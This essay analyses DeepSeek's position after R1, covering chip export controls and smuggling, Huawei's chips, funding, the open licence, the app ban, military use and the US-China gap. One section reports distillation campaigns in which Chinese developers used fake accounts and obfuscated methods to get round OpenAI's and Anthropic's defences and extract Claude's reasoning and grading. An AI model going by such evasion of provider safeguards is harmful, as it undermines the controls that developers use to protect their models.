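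Eighteen months after R1, DeepSeek was still as efficient as anyone, but its founder considered compute his main problem. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had learned to do without chips.

The export controls are only part of that problem, though. Liang also blames China's smaller investment in AI, and says that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train an 800-billion model even if it spent all of its new funding on compute. In The Low Down's translation, he also says that DeepSeek lags in high-quality training examples prepared by people, and that the bottleneck there is time, not money or chips.

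Liang's figure also conflicts with Patel and colleagues' estimate from early 2025. Even without its H20s, that estimate would come to 20,000 H100s and H800s, yet Liang describes most of DeepSeek's 20,000 as new. Perhaps the earlier estimate was too high, or many of those chips belonged to High-Flyer's trading business. Liang was also speaking to investors, so he had reason to emphasise how much more hardware DeepSeek needed.

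### Smuggled chips

*The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes a more awkward remark from the minutes. Liang said that large Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably meant chips that US rules bar from China.

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing V4, the successor to V3, on several thousand smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. Nvidia called the alleged smuggling far-fetched. Liang's remark makes this earlier report more believable, but he didn't say which chips DeepSeek obtained or whether it used them for V4.

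Other Chinese companies also seem to have found ways around the controls. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news, summarised a June report that big technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300, a restricted Blackwell chip, directly instead of through intermediaries. Companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

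Huang had long denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. At the Senate hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Senators questioned him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

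Smuggling is evidence that the controls leak, and Huang's testimony makes that evidence much harder to dismiss. But smuggling is also evidence against the February episode's story, because Chinese companies that had learned to manage without advanced American chips would have little reason to break the law to get them. Amodei's argument depends on how many chips were smuggled. Tens of thousands would be consistent with his view and millions would refute it, but neither Liang's remark nor Huang's admission settles which is closer.

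### Is China better off because of the controls?

The best argument that the export controls are backfiring concerns Huawei, the Chinese technology company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia give their money and technical help to Huawei instead. Huang, Nvidia's CEO, has said that the company has "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*. If Huawei eventually makes chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers, China will have a chip industry that the United States can't cut off, and the controls may have helped to build it.

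According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's chip supply, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Caixin Global reported that in November 2025 he predicted a surplus of computing power rather than a shortage.

Liang's reported remarks eight months later only partly support him. According to the minutes, Huawei's new 950 SuperPod, a system of many linked chips, is on a par with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and the main constraint is production capacity. DeepSeek is adapting its models to Huawei's chips and has developed its own programming language to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's software, with a reported performance loss of only 1% to 2%. But Huawei allotted DeepSeek just 16,000 of its Ascend 950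 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

US policy may be partly responsible for Huawei's limited capacity, because the controls also cover the equipment needed to make advanced chips. China would probably have supported a domestic chip industry even without the controls. They left China better off only if they sped up Huawei's progress enough to make up for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy in the meantime. That might turn out to be true in the 2030s, but it was not true of DeepSeek in 2026. Liang reportedly said the company bought Huawei's chips mainly to support the domestic industry.

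## What did DeepSeek's open release change between the US and China?

According to TwinMind's summary, the February episode used Liang's life to tell the story of the contest between the US and China. It contrasted his quiet company of inexperienced "bookworms" with Silicon Valley's loud chief executives and closed models.

Liang holds most of the views that the episode attributed to him, and he set them out in two interviews with 暗涌Waves, in May 2023 and July 2024, before R1 made him famous. But some of what the episode apparently said about his career and government ties was wrong, and what it said about DeepSeek's funding is out of date.

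### Originality and imitation

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that people often put Chinese AI one or two years behind American AI, but that the real gap was "the difference between originality and imitation" (ChinaTalk's translation). The episode apparently quoted this line in the wording that *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (Sun, 2025) had used a week earlier.

Most Chinese companies copied the structure of Meta's Llama models and concentrated on products. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted a product quickly, but he estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the best. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data. Together these meant they needed four times as much computing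 power, and copying Llama would not close that gap.

R1 only partly fits this ideal. The training method was DeepSeek's own, but the kind of model was OpenAI's.

The episode also romanticizes DeepSeek's staff a little. Liang told 暗涌Waves that experienced people tend to assume they know how to do something, while beginners have to work it out. But he described his team as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities, and 暗涌Waves also quotes him saying his hedge fund didn't deliberately avoid experienced people. Similarly, DeepSeek's researchers could use its chips without asking permission, but management decided which promising ideas got more resources.

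### The hedge fund, the government and outside money

According to TwinMind's summary, Liang "shocked everyone by walking away" from High-Flyer. He moved his attention to DeepSeek but kept the fund, which paid for DeepSeek and lent it staff. ChinaTalk still described High-Flyer as his in 2026. The description of Liang as a "villager" also needs qualifying. He said he grew up in a "fifth-tier city", an informal term for a small and relatively poor one. Chinese cities often include villages, so both descriptions could be right, but by 2021 he was running a fund of about 100 billion yuan.

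The summary also says the Chinese government appointed Liang "one and only AI leader of China". No good evidence supports this. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025 that Fidelity republished, reports only that officials invited him to a symposium on government policy, where he sat among academics, officials and the heads of state-owned companies. This was the meeting with Premier Li Qiang that the episode mentioned. A second machine summary, by Chaindesk, calls Liang only "an AI leader in China". Perhaps Altraide said that Liang was the only AI leader at the meeting, and TwinMind's software misreported this as a national appointment.

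DeepSeek had no outside investors in February 2025, as claimed, but this wasn't purely a matter of principle. In 2023 Liang said he was talking to possible funders, and that venture capitalists wanted to make money too quickly for a company that put research first. A year later he said only that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term". The claim that it had "no commercialization plans" was an exaggeration even then, because DeepSeek was already selling access to its models at a small profit.

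DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company completed a second round of $15 billion in October. DeepSeek had also hired a bank to prepare a Shanghai listing, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

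A national AI fund contributed about 980 million yuan to the June round, or 2% of the total. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) reports that all the other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and got no votes. In the leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang says that DeepSeek has to earn its own money because "the government won't give me a single cent", which is no longer literally true. ChinaTalk reads the remark as reassurance that he would manage the investors' money carefully.

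### What the licence allowed

R1's MIT licence requires only that anyone who redistributes the model keep the copyright notice and licence text. DeepSeek also explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to train competing models. DeepSeek can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek didn't release R1's training data or its full training code, so outsiders can run R1 and train it further but can't reproduce it exactly. They also can't search the data for text written by ChatGPT, a search that would help settle OpenAI's accusation.

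Liang argued in 2024 that secrecy would protect a company only briefly, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its work, and that doing so helped it recruit engineers, who like to see others build on what they've made. He also wanted other companies to develop products on top of DeepSeek's models so that it could concentrate on research.

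Publishing the weights also leaves plenty to sell. Few customers want to buy and maintain the servers that R1 needs, so many pay DeepSeek to run the model for them. In February 2025 DeepSeek put R1's daily sales at $562,027, with a profit margin of 545%. The percentage is relative to cost:

$562,027 ÷ 6.45 ≈ $87,000 a day in computing costs

The sales figure was theoretical. DeepSeek calculated it as if it had charged R1's full price for all use, even though its app was free and V3 was cheaper. But sales grew to an annual rate of $1 billion by September 2026, and Liang told investors that higher prices had not driven customers away, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

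This business is vulnerable because any cloud company can also run R1 without paying DeepSeek. To compete, DeepSeek has to run its own model more cheaply or better than they do. Liang seems comfortable with that. According to The Low Down, he told investors that AI companies would never make windfall profits, and that those with the lowest costs would earn "a bit more".

His argument about the team has held up less well. 金融界 reports that Xiaomi hired a main contributor to V3, Tencent hired a main author of DeepSeek's first large model, and ByteDance hired Guo Daya, the first author of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's staff held share options, but without outside investors nobody could say what they were worth. Liang reportedly wants a stock market listing partly so that he can pay people enough to stay. A company that publishes its models and relies on its researchers' knowledge is especially vulnerable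 to competitors hiring them.

### The app and the weights

Australia issued the ban that the episode mentioned on 4 February 2025, a week before the episode came out. The order required government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices.

The risk depends on how someone uses the model. When an official types a question or pastes a confidential document into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to the company's servers in China, where the law can require companies to help the intelligence services. If an agency instead runs R1's weights on its own servers, the text doesn't have to leave the building, and DeepSeek doesn't know that anyone is using the model.

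The ban was therefore a sensible precaution for the app, even without evidence that DeepSeek had misused anyone's data. It is not much evidence about the safety of the weights, which have their own risks because a model can write insecure code or give slanted answers wherever it runs. R1 avoids subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or gives the official Chinese line on them, even when people run it outside China. Because the weights are open, others can try to correct this. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer such questions.

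### Did DeepSeek steal from OpenAI?

OpenAI said it was looking at signs that DeepSeek had broken its terms of use by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It did not accuse DeepSeek of breaking in and copying the models themselves. Altraide's word, "theft", is a strong one for this, since misusing a service's output is a breach of contract, and it isn't clear that anyone owns the copyright in text written by an AI.

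OpenAI published no evidence at the time. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, which it also released publicly. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters story in The News. Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. These allegations are more specific, but they are still OpenAI's own account, and they mostly concern the period after R1.

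It is hard to tell how much R1 itself learned from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to the Nature paper, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some indirect learning is therefore very likely. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. R1-Zero learned to reason from problems whose answers a program could check. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack", and cited DeepSeek's own paper on its use of external data. Using external data is normal and doesn't show where the data came from.

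Many people replied that OpenAI had no right to complain, because it had trained its models on other people's writing without permission. The New York Times had sued it for this in 2023. People responded the same way to Anthropic's later accusations, and Fortune (2026) mentioned the $1.5 billion Anthropic had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged.

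Anthropic published much more detail than OpenAI. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its model, Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

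| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | June 2026 |

Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The accounts were used to ask Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, grade answers against a set of criteria, and rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. The reasoning would provide worked examples for training a reasoning model, and the grades would provide a training signal.

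The February accusation attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. At 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of V3's training data. Good exchanges could still be useful in that quantity, because a reasoning model's later training uses far fewer examples. DeepSeek made its distilled models with about 800,000. But the 150,000 exchanges could not account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

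Anthropic argued that distillation explains much of China's apparent progress, and that people wrongly take that progress as proof that export controls have failed. The company competes with Chinese developers and has long supported the controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It has much stronger evidence of suspicious accounts than of Chinese models depending on them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to companies using fake accounts to distill a competitor's models.

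The accusations continued in September, when Anthropic said it had disrupted such activity by seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and, again, DeepSeek, according to a news report on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

### Military use

According to TwinMind's summary, there were unanswered questions about military uses of AI in China, and Google and OpenAI were becoming more tolerant of military work. The second point is right. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons a week before the episode came out. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, a year before R1, so DeepSeek can't have caused that change.

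In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to the US commerce secretary about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek and what they meant for national security. The committee's file name refers to use by the PLA, the Chinese military.

Open weights make this kind of evidence hard to interpret. The MIT licence has no restrictions on use, so the Chinese and American militaries can both download R1 without DeepSeek's help. If Chinese soldiers use the model, that doesn't prove that DeepSeek works for them. A stricter licence would do little to prevent military use. Meta's licence prohibited military use of Llama, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on the model.

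### Was it a "Sputnik moment"?

The episode apparently claimed that R1 changed the perceived balance of power in AI. According to Freethink's *How DeepSeek rewrote the rules of the AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call".

The Sputnik comparison fits the public reaction. Many Americans had assumed that a rival was well behind, and they learned otherwise from a single event that anyone could understand. The comparison fits the technology poorly, because the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, whereas DeepSeek matched something OpenAI had already built. DeepSeek also published its methods for its rivals to use, while the Soviet programme was secret. Amodei's argument that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing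 trend weakens the comparison further. Nor did the United States need the kind of prompting to act that it had needed in 1957. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1's release and before the market fell.

R1 had a clearer effect on attitudes to open models. Within two weeks of its release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In China, Baidu, which had defended closed models, announced in February 2025 that it would open its own. DeepSeek's V2 model had already set off a price war among Chinese companies in May 2024, eight months before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

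### The gap in late 2026

China did not overtake the United States. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. R1 came out four months after the preview version of o1 and about six weeks after the full version, so the gap is much the same as it was then. The estimate leaves out unreleased models. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same.

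The best open-weight model was Chinese, but it was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot rather than DeepSeek. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models. The United States therefore leads overall, but China leads in models that anyone can download, which is probably the most lasting change since R1. DeepSeek isn't solely responsible for that change, since Alibaba was publishing good open models before R1.

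The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. After roughly that long, anyone can download hacking abilities that closed developers still keep behind safeguards. This is the best argument for restricting open models, but it applies to American models as much as to Chinese ones. Anthropic makes a narrower case against distilled models, saying they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. According to ASIS, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar argument in an April 2026 memo and warned that cheap copies would undercut American companies.

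The US government has found it hard to act on these worries. In June 2026 it was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but did not go ahead, according to Lawfare. Lawfare thought penalties for particular companies were a promising deterrent, but that the wider trade relationship with China made them hard to impose. Blacklisting DeepSeek would also have had little effect on the models it had already released, because the Entity List limits exports to a company. Americans could have kept running the copies of R1 they already had.
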